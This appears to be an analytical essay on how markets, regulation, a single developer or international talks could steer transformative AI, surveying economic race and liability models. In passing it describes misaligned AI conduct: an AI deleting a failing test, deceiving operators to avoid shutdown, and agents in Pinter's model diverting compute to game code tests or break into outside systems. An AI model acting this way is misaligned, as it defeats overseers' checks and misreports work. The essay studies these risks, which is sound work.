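# Markets, Regulation, a Single Developer or International Deliberation: Four Strategies for Steering Transformative AI

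## The problem and the four strategies

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, for example by automating most scientific and technical research. *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock's essay on how governments should prepare for it, takes seriously the chance that a change of that size arrives within years, whereas the Industrial Revolution took generations. The leading developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, are the most likely to build transformative AI.

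An aligned system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend and does not work against people. Misalignment can be as mundane as a coding program that deletes a failing test to make its results look good, or as serious as a system that deceives its operators to avoid a shutdown. Alignment takes researchers, computing power and months of testing, and sometimes the developer must also give up some performance. Together, these make up the safety cost, which many writers call the alignment tax.

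Speed, meanwhile, earns customers and investment. There are four broad strategies for getting the leading developers to take on the burden of safety anyway: let markets reward safety, require it by law, help one favoured developer finish first and alone, or agree on limits through international talks.

### Why each company hurries

Part of the problem is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on others, so whoever causes it does not consider it when deciding what to do. If a company's model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the loss unless somebody makes the company pay.

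The other part is competition. Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 10 units. If they move at the same speed, they take 5 each. If only one hurries, it takes 8 and its rival takes 2. A company that takes care spends 1 on safety. Each company that hurries makes an accident more likely, which adds an expected loss of 2 for A and 2 for B. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B takes care | B hurries |
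|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 4, 4 | −1, 6 |
| **A hurries** | 6, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by taking care and 6 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets −1 by taking care and 1 by hurrying. So A hurries whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing here means developing faster than the developers would jointly choose, because each fears being overtaken. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise defines an AI race by competitive pressure to deploy AI unsafely even though nobody gains from it.

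The table leaves out everyone outside the two companies. Whether an accident did these people 100 or 1,000 units of harm, A and B would make the same choices. Even a company with no rival would spend too little on safety if most of the damage fell on others, so this externality would remain after the race ended.

The numbers are invented, and the size of the accident loss matters a great deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers countries that choose between racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and pausing, and that may regard catastrophe as worse than defeat by a rival. It finds that the dilemma can then turn into a game of trust. The same can happen to A and B. Suppose each loses 5 if one company hurries and 8 if both do (less than double, since a ruinous accident can happen only once). Hurrying alone now brings A 8 − 5 = 3, which is worse than the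 4 from mutual care. Yet if B hurries, A still does better by hurrying (5 − 8 = −3) than by taking care (2 − 1 − 5 = −4). Both taking care is now stable, but so is both hurrying, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. The players' estimates of the probability of catastrophe therefore matter a great deal. The paper uses 15 per cent, well above the median forecasts of around 5 per cent for human extinction, because it also counts outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control.

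In the printed table, the payoff from hurrying is 2 higher than the payoff from care in either column. Lost customers, a higher insurance premium or a fine would reverse the choice if it reduced the payoff from hurrying by more than 2. A fine must account for the odds of detection, so if regulators catch one offender in four, it must exceed 8. A company can also try pacing, which means slowing its capability research so that safety work can catch up. But a company that paces alone gets a payoff of −1. This is why there is interest in a common rule, a single limit on development that binds all developers at once.

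### Who acts, and what has to go right

The market-based strategy relies on financial pressure from investors, insurers, customers who prefer dependable products, and injured people who sue. It is attractive because no official needs to know in advance which safety measures are best, and each developer can look for the cheapest one that works. Winter and Bullock grant that developers have strong reasons to avoid a disaster that would ruin their reputation and provoke regulators to act against them. Concern for reputation also gives companies some reason to keep voluntary commitments, which are published promises that no authority can enforce. The strategy is sufficient only if buyers and insurers can tell a safe system from one that merely looks safe, and courts can trace a harm to its source and collect the damages.

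The characteristic failure of markets is to leave catastrophic risks unpriced. A company worth $500 billion that risks causing $50 trillion of damage can lose at most 1% of that amount, so neither a lawsuit nor the fear of one makes it take the rest into account. Winter and Bullock count the gravest risks, including those to national security and democratic stability, among the externalities that markets handle poorly.

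Under the regulation-based strategy, legislators, regulators and courts impose legal duties on developers and penalize breaches. The duties apply to every developer in the jurisdiction, so a company that takes costly safety measures need not fear that a domestic rival will lawfully skip them. The strategy works only if regulators know what to require and can detect breaches, and if developers have no more lenient jurisdiction to move to.

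Each of those conditions can fail, and ignorance is the hardest problem to fix. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to guide, describes an "evidence dilemma": officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and officials who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report adds that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a regulator who relies on testing before release could miss a dangerous ability. Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it should restrain, is a particular hazard where only those companies have the expertise. Strict rules may also drive development to countries with less oversight. Winter and Bullock propose that governments build their capacity first, through reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers,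 testing programmes and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. This is a fair answer to ignorance, but it does less to keep development from moving abroad, and it presumes that legislators will use the capacity in time.

In the single-winner strategy, a government, a coalition or a group of investors helps one developer, private or public, reach transformative AI first and alone. The backer concentrates money, chips and talent in that developer and may also put obstacles in the way of others. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a version in which the best researchers gather in a single project and solve safety while they build the AI. For the strategy to work, the developer's lead must be large enough that it can do the necessary safety work without being overtaken, and it must choose to do that work.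 Its AI must turn out aligned. Afterwards, the developer must be able to keep others from building something worse, and somebody must be able to hold the developer to account.

Backing a single developer fails if the backers pick the wrong one, or a competent one that answers to nobody. The strategy risks power concentration, in which one group gains so much control over AI that nobody can check it, and that outcome is close to what the strategy aims for. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, considers merging all transformative AI development into one global project and warns that this might be worse than the problem it is meant to solve.

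In international deliberation, states, experts or citizens of several countries reason towards shared rules through summits, scientific panels, citizens' assemblies or treaty talks. This strategy works through agreement, which can remove the fear that drives a race if the parties trust it. They must reach a similar view of the danger while there is still time to act, and they need verification, which means ways to confirm that the other parties are keeping the agreement.

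International deliberation usually fails through delay or an agreement that nobody enforces. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes two obstacles. States cannot credibly promise to forgo a military advantage when an adversary might cheat, and the definitive proof of catastrophic risk that might persuade them would require the catastrophe itself. Turchin and colleagues consider a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects its members' nuclear facilities. They conclude that an agency able to contain AI would need the power to use force, and would amount to a world government for that one purpose. They may overstate this. In a game of trust, parties that can see each other's conduct have their own reason to comply, so inspectors might accomplish much without force.

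### Older ways of dividing the field

In the 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough skill and money for a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large body, such as a legislature or the community of states. A unanimous strategy fails if a single party defects, and Yudkowsky thought such strategies unworkable. In these terms, speeding up a desirable technology takes a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one takes a majoritarian strategy, and halting it tends to take a unanimous one.

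The kind of strategy needed for AI depends on how much damage one bad system can do. If no single defector can cause a global catastrophe, a majority of well-built systems can contain the rest, and laws that most developers obey may be enough. If the first system to pass some threshold of ability decides the outcome for everyone, one careful project could be enough, provided it succeeds on the first try. Yudkowsky expected sharp jumps in ability, so he leaned towards the careful project. He also argued in the chapter that technical preparation for a sharp jump does no harm if the jump never comes, whereas a plan that relies on slow progress fails catastrophically if one occurs.

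This argument works well for alignment research, which is useful however fast AI progresses. It works less well for the single-winner strategy, because a race to be first could alarm rivals and give the winner too much power even if progress turned out to be slow. A local effort has also become much more expensive. Yudkowsky gave a hundred million dollars as an example of a sum that was hard but possible to raise, while Bengio and colleagues report announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions.

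Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, focused on the risk of accidents. In a set of slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) listed safety engineering, regulation of some kinds of AI, and "radical solutions" such as extreme surveillance. He thought a complete plan was probably too hard, and recommended work on how well informed, coordinated and technically prepared people will be when the time comes. A year later, in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Dewey (2015) asked how to end the danger from a fast takeoff, a rapid leap from modest ability to superintelligence. If every AI project carries some risk of a disastrous takeoff, the chance of survival decays exponentially with the number of projects. At an assumed risk of 5 per cent per project, it is 36 per cent after twenty projects and 8 per cent after fifty. Lowering the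 risk per project only delays disaster, so a strategy is also needed to end the period of risk.

Dewey found four classes of strategy that plausibly could:

- international coordination;
- a sovereign AI, meaning a superintelligent system that acts independently on a global scale;
- a project that AI has made powerful enough to stop the others;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

All of these except international coordination put one party, human or machine, far enough ahead to restrain everyone else, so they belong with the single-winner strategy. Markets are absent, and government regulation appears partly as an event that any strategy has to survive. This is reasonable for a takeoff within days or weeks, because premiums and lawsuits take years to work. If progress is slower, markets and national laws have time to act, and a comparison that leaves them out is incomplete.

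### Mixtures

In practice, the strategies can be combined. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, so that the state creates the demand and private insurers set the price. Governments can back one developer and regulate it closely; the single global project in *The Tragedy of Productivity* is either a heavily regulated monopoly or an international consortium. States that sign a treaty usually implement it through national law. Turchin and colleagues suggest that similar bans in the most developed countries could substitute for a global ban. They also note that a safety method that works for one AI doesn't make others safe until something spreads it, such as an international agreement or the dominance of the first system that uses it.

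Combining strategies does not automatically fix their individual faults. Compulsory insurance covers companies that would never have bought a policy, but insurers still have to price a catastrophe without precedent. Regulation makes the single developer that wins the race formally accountable, but the regulator still has to be able to check an organisation that may have become more powerful than the state.

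As of December 2026, no government has adopted any of the four strategies in pure form. Rival developers in the United States (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and China (including Moonshot and Alibaba) are training ever more capable models. In February, Bengio and colleagues treated AI that speeds up AI research as one possible cause of a dramatic acceleration by 2030. By December, AI was speeding up AI research, writing most of the code at leading developers and doing a growing share of their research. A few jurisdictions have turned some safety practices into legal duties, but no common rule binds developers in both countries. Much else depends on voluntary commitments, such as the documents twelve companies published or updated in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of their most capable models.

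### What could count as evidence

Nobody has yet steered transformative AI by any of these strategies, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models derive what developers would do from payoffs like those in the table, but cannot establish which payoffs are the real ones. Strategic arguments include considerations that are hard to put into equations, but often depend on a disputed premise, such as the speed of takeoff. In experiments, researchers can watch real people race, make pledges and punish each other, though usually for small sums. Nuclear power and other earlier technologies involved high stakes and real governments, but did not help design their own successors, as AI might.

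The evidence closest to transformative AI comes from how AI companies behave, what effects AI laws have and how international talks proceed. This evidence is also recent, and it shows how people behave before the largest gains and dangers are close. Researchers can ask directly about the future through surveys, expert panels and simulated crises, but the participants have not experienced it. These kinds of evidence are flawed for different reasons, so a finding supported by several of them deserves more confidence than one that rests on a single model or precedent.

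## Models of the race between developers

The payoff table for companies A and B has only two players with two choices each. Economists and philosophers have built richer models, in which developers choose how careful to be or how fast to go, and those choices determine the danger. Researchers can use these models to study what changes when a third developer enters, when each developer is liable for the harm it causes, or when all developers must follow the same rule.

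### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Here e is the level of hostility between teams, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

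Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which gives an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if μ is at least en. When μ is less than en, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. A larger μ lowers the danger because the race then depends more on capability, and a team gains less by reducing safety.

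Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows everybody's. At μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

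Knowledge is harmful here because a team that knows its rivals' capabilities also knows when cutting safety will help it win. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e (up to a maximum of 1). If the second team is close behind, the strongest team has to cut safety almost to nothing to stay ahead.

There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and the winner in a large field is seldom weak. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the danger in that case falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when μ and hostility are both low. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper, adds that the accuracy of beliefs matters. A developer that overestimates a rival may put too much into capability,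 while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. The first model alone is therefore not enough to justify recommending secrecy.

Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging groups to merge and nations to build trust, share discoveries or agree on common aims. Merging reduces the number of teams (n), which is a step towards the single-developer strategy. Trust reduces the enmity between teams (e), which is one aim of international deliberation. The model does not include customers, courts or regulators.

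### How many firms, and how well supplied

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Each firm divides a budget between speed and safety. In the model, if a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

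Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm that had dropped out as much as one that had stayed in, so each may as well stay and hope to win. This would explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while spending billions on the race, and why they might sincerely want a rule that binds everyone.

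The critical number also matters for policy on chips and money. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it increases the danger only when there are many firms. When there are few, it can reduce the danger, because firms can invest in both safety and speed. A blanket limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in having fewer firms and, under some conditions, in a cautious public project, which would lead private competitors to take more care. Such a project is a milder policy than the single-winner strategy because it does not have to finish first or alone.

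### The value of a month of delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race over a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers puts a constant share of its computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and lowers the danger at every later stage. A slower developer therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, though it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out every developer's stake.

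The model measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the base of natural logarithms, so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H.

Whether a developer would accept a month's delay depends on how much the delay reduces its expected payoff. Profits arrive a month later, which reduces the payoff by a fraction r, the monthly discount rate. The developer also becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much an early arrival counts. Let π be the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. If all N developers start level and one delays by a month, its expected payoff falls by a further fraction κ(N − 1)π/N.

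In return, the month removes hazard. But each developer creates only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so by slowing alone it improves everyone's prospects, including its own, by only V/N. It accepts the month if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

and multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, which gives a hurdle of 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule the developers slow down together, so nobody's odds change and the whole of V counts. They should then accept any month of delay worth more than r (0.25 per cent). A month of delay worth 5 per cent, twenty times r, would benefit the developers jointly, but none of them would take it alone because it falls below the racing hurdle.

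This holds even if the first developer to arrive does not take everything. With κ at 7.5 per cent, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are level.

### Four strategies in one model

The pairing in the second column below is a loose interpretation, since Gan did not set out to compare the four strategies, but it allows us to compare them with the technology held constant.

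| Case in Gan's model | Strategy it resembles | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | Markets without liability | 50% | 75% |
| One of the three slows to the common-rule pace | Voluntary restraint | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 57% |
| Every developer must spend 25% of compute on safety | Regulation of safety effort | 75% | 53.6% |
| Two developers race | A step towards a single winner | 11% | 53% |
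| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | Regulation of speed, with limited patience | 7.7% | 47% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard its own research adds | Markets with ideal liability | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | Regulation of speed, or a treaty that binds everyone | 0.06% | about 6% |
| One developer | Single winner | 0.06% | about 6% |

In the ideal-liability case, each developer weighs the full V instead of V/N, and its hurdle falls to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 per cent a month. This removes the externality between developers, but the contest still keeps them well above the common-rule pace. Even ideal liability covers only what developers stand to lose, not the public's losses.

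The safety mandate also leads developers to speed up, because extra safety research makes each month of delay less valuable. They accelerate until they have no compute left to move into capability research. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, this shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 16. The mandate still helps, but combining the same 25 per cent with a common rule on speed would bring the danger down to 4.1 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, also leaves speed to each company. Gan therefore concludes that it won't slow the race and can reduce the danger only through safety effort. The model can't be used to predict how well the accord's audits and oversight would work.

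A developer that slows alone achieves 27 per cent of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 per cent research, but with a smaller prize, a modest slowdown could make them speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible commitments, which in their model lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, a promise by all three developers to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

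The single-developer row comes from setting N = 1. The term κ(N − 1)π vanishes, Nr becomes r, and the hurdle is 0.25 per cent, the same as under a common rule. Gan states the formula for two or more developers, but it also holds for one, because a sole developer's payoff differs from the joint payoff under a common rule only by a constant factor, so the same research share maximizes both. Gan also tried a version where each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, so that fewer developers mean less danger at any given speed. In that version, a single developer faces a hurdle of 0.75 per cent and ends up with a risk of about 4 per cent.

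This is the best case for the single-winner strategy, and it leaves out most of what worries people about that strategy. Any outcome without a catastrophe counts as a success, whatever the winner wants to do with its AI and however much power it gains over everyone else. The developer also has no foreign rivals.

Three developers could also reach 6 per cent without a common rule if each published every capability finding at once. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's research would advance everyone's capability. Gan shows that the hurdle then falls to r. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

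The common-rule row warrants some scepticism, because a research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt and the takeoff period would last 69 months. If governments and investors would tolerate a delay of only 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is higher than under ideal liability. That comparison is uneven, because under the same arrival formula ideal liability would delay the end of the takeoff by about 19 months. The ranking depends a good deal on how long each strategy delays the end of the takeoff.

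### Where the numbers come from

The 75 per cent for a full-speed race, the 18 months and the three companies are all inputs that Gan took from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also used the post's figure of 40 per cent for a race under strict risk limits to set how quickly safety research yields benefits. The forecasters gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. The numbers are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. Gan then chose κ so that three racing developers would settle on 50 per cent research.

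With a baseline risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule still helps, cutting the danger to 3.8 per cent. The racing hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month, about 7 times the common-rule hurdle, compared with 33 times at the high baseline. Ideal liability also becomes slightly better than abolishing the contest while leaving the externality in place, with a danger of about 8 per cent against 10. At the high baseline, abolishing the contest is far better, with a danger of 12 per cent against 33. The case for liability over measures that reduce the prize for being first is therefore stronger for those who think the danger is moderate.

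If the baseline is below about 12 per cent or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers settle on 50 per cent research. The most important assumption is that more time makes AI safer. If safety research taught nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and Gan finds that neither racing developers nor developers under a common rule would slow down.

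### A rival abroad

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind and learns from the leader's progress. A country whose developers keep to a research share of 0.06 per cent loses its lead after about 13.6 months. It needs a share of at least 0.85 per cent to stay ahead until it finishes, and at that minimum the worldwide danger is 72 per cent. The best constant share that preserves the lead is 2.5 per cent, which leaves a danger of 57 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in an unrestrained race. More than half of that 57 per cent comes from the follower. These figures assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other. If the follower carries on regardless, the danger rises from 57 to 83 per cent.

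A single national developer would be just as exposed, since it would choose the same 0.06 per cent. The results in both 6 per cent rows therefore depend on some way to restrain foreign developers.

National regulation can do harm. The AI Futures Project suggested capping each company's risk per month, and Gan tested such a cap. It reduced the danger from the leader alone from 75 to 65 per cent, but raised the worldwide danger from 80 to 97 per cent when a foreign follower was racing. A cap slows development mainly in the late stages, so the follower can catch up just when AI is most dangerous. Requiring a minimum share of compute to go to customers and safety spreads the delay over the whole period, and the best version of this rule reduced the danger to 41 per cent.

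### When firms would rather pace

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one speed and keeps to it. Real companies watch each other and adjust, which can make restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

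Suppose both firms stand exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g without risk, and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). At a discount rate r, this is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the risk of losing everything grows too. Fudenberg and Koh condense that risk into an effective hazard, λ_eff, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ_eff). Both firms prefer joint pacing, or are indifferent, when

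r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ_eff,

which simplifies to λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ_eff = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the condition holds. Pacing has a value of 1/2.5 = 0.40, and racing has a value of 1/2.9 = 0.345.

Whether firms will actually pace is a separate matter. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither firm gains by leaving alone, and there are two cutoffs for λ_eff:

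- Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.5, firms race and cannot sustain permanent joint pacing.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, here 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower cutoff is also the condition for preferring joint pacing. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more by slowing alone than by slowing with its rival. If both firms slow down, each gives up profit growth from its own progress but escapes some harm from its rival's. A firm that slows alone gives up that growth and still suffers the harm.

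In the example, 0.9 lies between the cutoffs, so two firms that would both rather pace can still be stuck in a race. In one case from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up and then resumes. If the rival races throughout, the firm earns 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would earn by racing at once. This is the game of trust from the payoff table with heavier accident losses, except that the firms can now respond to each other. Between the cutoffs, a government or a summit may only have to give each firm good reason to expect restraint from the other. Below 0.5, the firms want to race, so slowing them requires changing their payoffs.

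Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if safety starts far behind capability, the leading firm keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of high risk and lost growth. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to sustain before the firms have gone far beyond what they can make safe.

Enough danger deters racing in some models but not in all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe is. The results differ because of what a firm can do about the risk on its own. If disaster is equally likely whoever deploys first, its size does not affect the choice between going first and going second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm that slows down reduces the hazard immediately, if only temporarily, and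 when the hazard is high enough, that reduction is worth the lost ground.

### Hidden progress

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of an advance only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability starts to earn money, create risk and be visible only at deployment. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race unseen for a time L. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival cannot close if both race at full speed.

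In an extension of the example, the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. With no lag, a firm that starts racing gets 0.345, less than the 0.40 from pacing, so it has no reason to cheat. As the lag grows, the reward for cheating rises towards 0.417. It passes 0.40 at a lag of about 0.61, in units of the time a racing firm needs to raise its capability by one, and pacing collapses at longer lags. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and if it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by tracking unreleased models.

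Armstrong and colleagues reach the seemingly opposite finding, that information makes races more dangerous, because teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react. Those teams can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to respond to a breach, and the prospect of a response deters breaches. For a race that lasts months or years, with visible product releases, repeated interaction seems the more realistic assumption.

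Between states, shortening the lag depends on verification. Gan studies two countries that agree to pause capability research. The agreement is sustainable only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. Chips and data centres keep accumulating during the pause, so the time a secret programme in the trailing country would need to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to fewer than 6 after two years. Deterrence requires more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, cooperation stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start. If the two countries also commit to equal safety research, and can verify it, the pause lasts 25.5 months. These durations depend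 on invented national payoffs, but the mechanism does not, so a pause that doesn't restrict chip production needs verification that improves over time.

### Assumptions that decide the result

In some models, competition can slow deployment as well as speed it up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But firms may also wait for a rival to deploy first so that they can learn from its experience, and then too few enter. Which effect dominates depends on how much a firm gains by being first and how much it can learn by watching. For leading developers today, the gain from being first seems much larger, though this may not hold for some uses, such as medicine, where firms would learn a good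 deal from a rival's accident.

In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, every player knows the hazard and agrees on it. If one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms believed that the effective hazard was 0.3 rather than 0.9, it would value racing at 0.435 and pacing at 0.40, so it would race even if its rival was sure to pace. Real developers and governments disagree about the danger by more than that. International deliberation is largely an effort to narrow such disagreements, so models that begin with a shared estimate leave out the hardest part of the strategy.

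The models also leave out the hardest part of the other strategies. They assume that a common rule applies without a legislature having to pass it or a company capturing the regulator, that defendants under ideal liability can always pay, and that the single developer stays ahead without anybody having to choose it or defend its lead. The probabilities in the comparison are best read as what each strategy could achieve if it worked as designed. Such models are better at exposing side effects, such as a safety mandate that speeds up the race or a cap on risk that helps a foreign rival, and at identifying what somebody would have to measure before trusting the rankings. For Gan's ranking, that means measuring how much a month of delay improves safety and how much a month's lead is worth.

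## Models of markets, liability and insurance

The race models largely leave out the customers, courts and insurers that the market-based strategy relies on. Other models include them, but mostly cover accidents much smaller than a catastrophe.

### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that use it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give wrong legal advice about cancelled bookings. When this happens, the agency loses customers or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a model that reduces these losses.

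In the model, the provider first decides how much to invest in safety, which means gathering data for safety training. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider. Next, the firms decide how much safety training to add themselves, using data that fits their own products better. Finally, they choose how much to produce, and the market sets the prices.

A firm that makes its chatbot safer lowers its cost per sale and can take sales from its rivals, so the industry as a whole gains less than the firm does. Suppose there are m firms, and let γ measure how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm values a cut in its own costs (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as highly as the industry does. For five firms and γ = 0.5, this is 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3. The firms therefore invest more in safety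 than would maximize their combined profit.

That is a low bar. If we also count how consumers benefit from cheaper and more plentiful products, the same five firms invest slightly too little, and they invest too much only if γ is above about 0.59. Even this broader standard leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. More competitors don't always mean more safety, because each firm then sells less and gains less from lowering its cost per sale.

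The provider may invest less in safety than would be best even for the industry itself. Its safety work helps every customer, but it recovers only what it can negotiate in fees. Suppose $10 million of extra safety training would save the customers $15 million in total, and the provider can secure half of any gain. It would get back $7.5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The customers would be better off paying for it together, but each negotiates alone. In the model, a legal minimum or higher fines for accidents would raise investment but also cut profits, and a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy to the provider would avoid that problem, but taxpayers would pay for it.

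Tsoy models errors, such as toxic output and bad advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data and cost some firm money when they happen. The model excludes catastrophic risk, and its main version has a single provider, so there is no race. It gives some support to the market-based strategy for the everyday reliability of products, but in the model the weak point is the leading developers, whose models everybody else builds on.

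### Prices and misaligned agents

Profit might also restrain a misaligned AI system. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent splits this capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test of its code without writing the software the firm needs. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorized task, and the owner cannot directly control the split.

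If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Each additional unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, because such work is scarcer and the labour that goes with it is cheaper. This gives the agents a reason to divert less. With the values in Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity cuts output by only 13 per cent but raises the value of one more useful unit by 74 per cent.

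Diversion can also harm other firms, for instance when an agent breaks into systems outside its own company. Pinter therefore assumes that total diversion raises the probability of a shared loss, which destroys part of everybody's income. The more likely this loss is, the less profit an agent can expect from useful work. Its score doesn't fall, because it gets credit for passing the test today even if the firm loses its income tomorrow. Shared risk thus pushes agents back towards diversion, and there can be two stable outcomes:

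| | Low diversion | High diversion |
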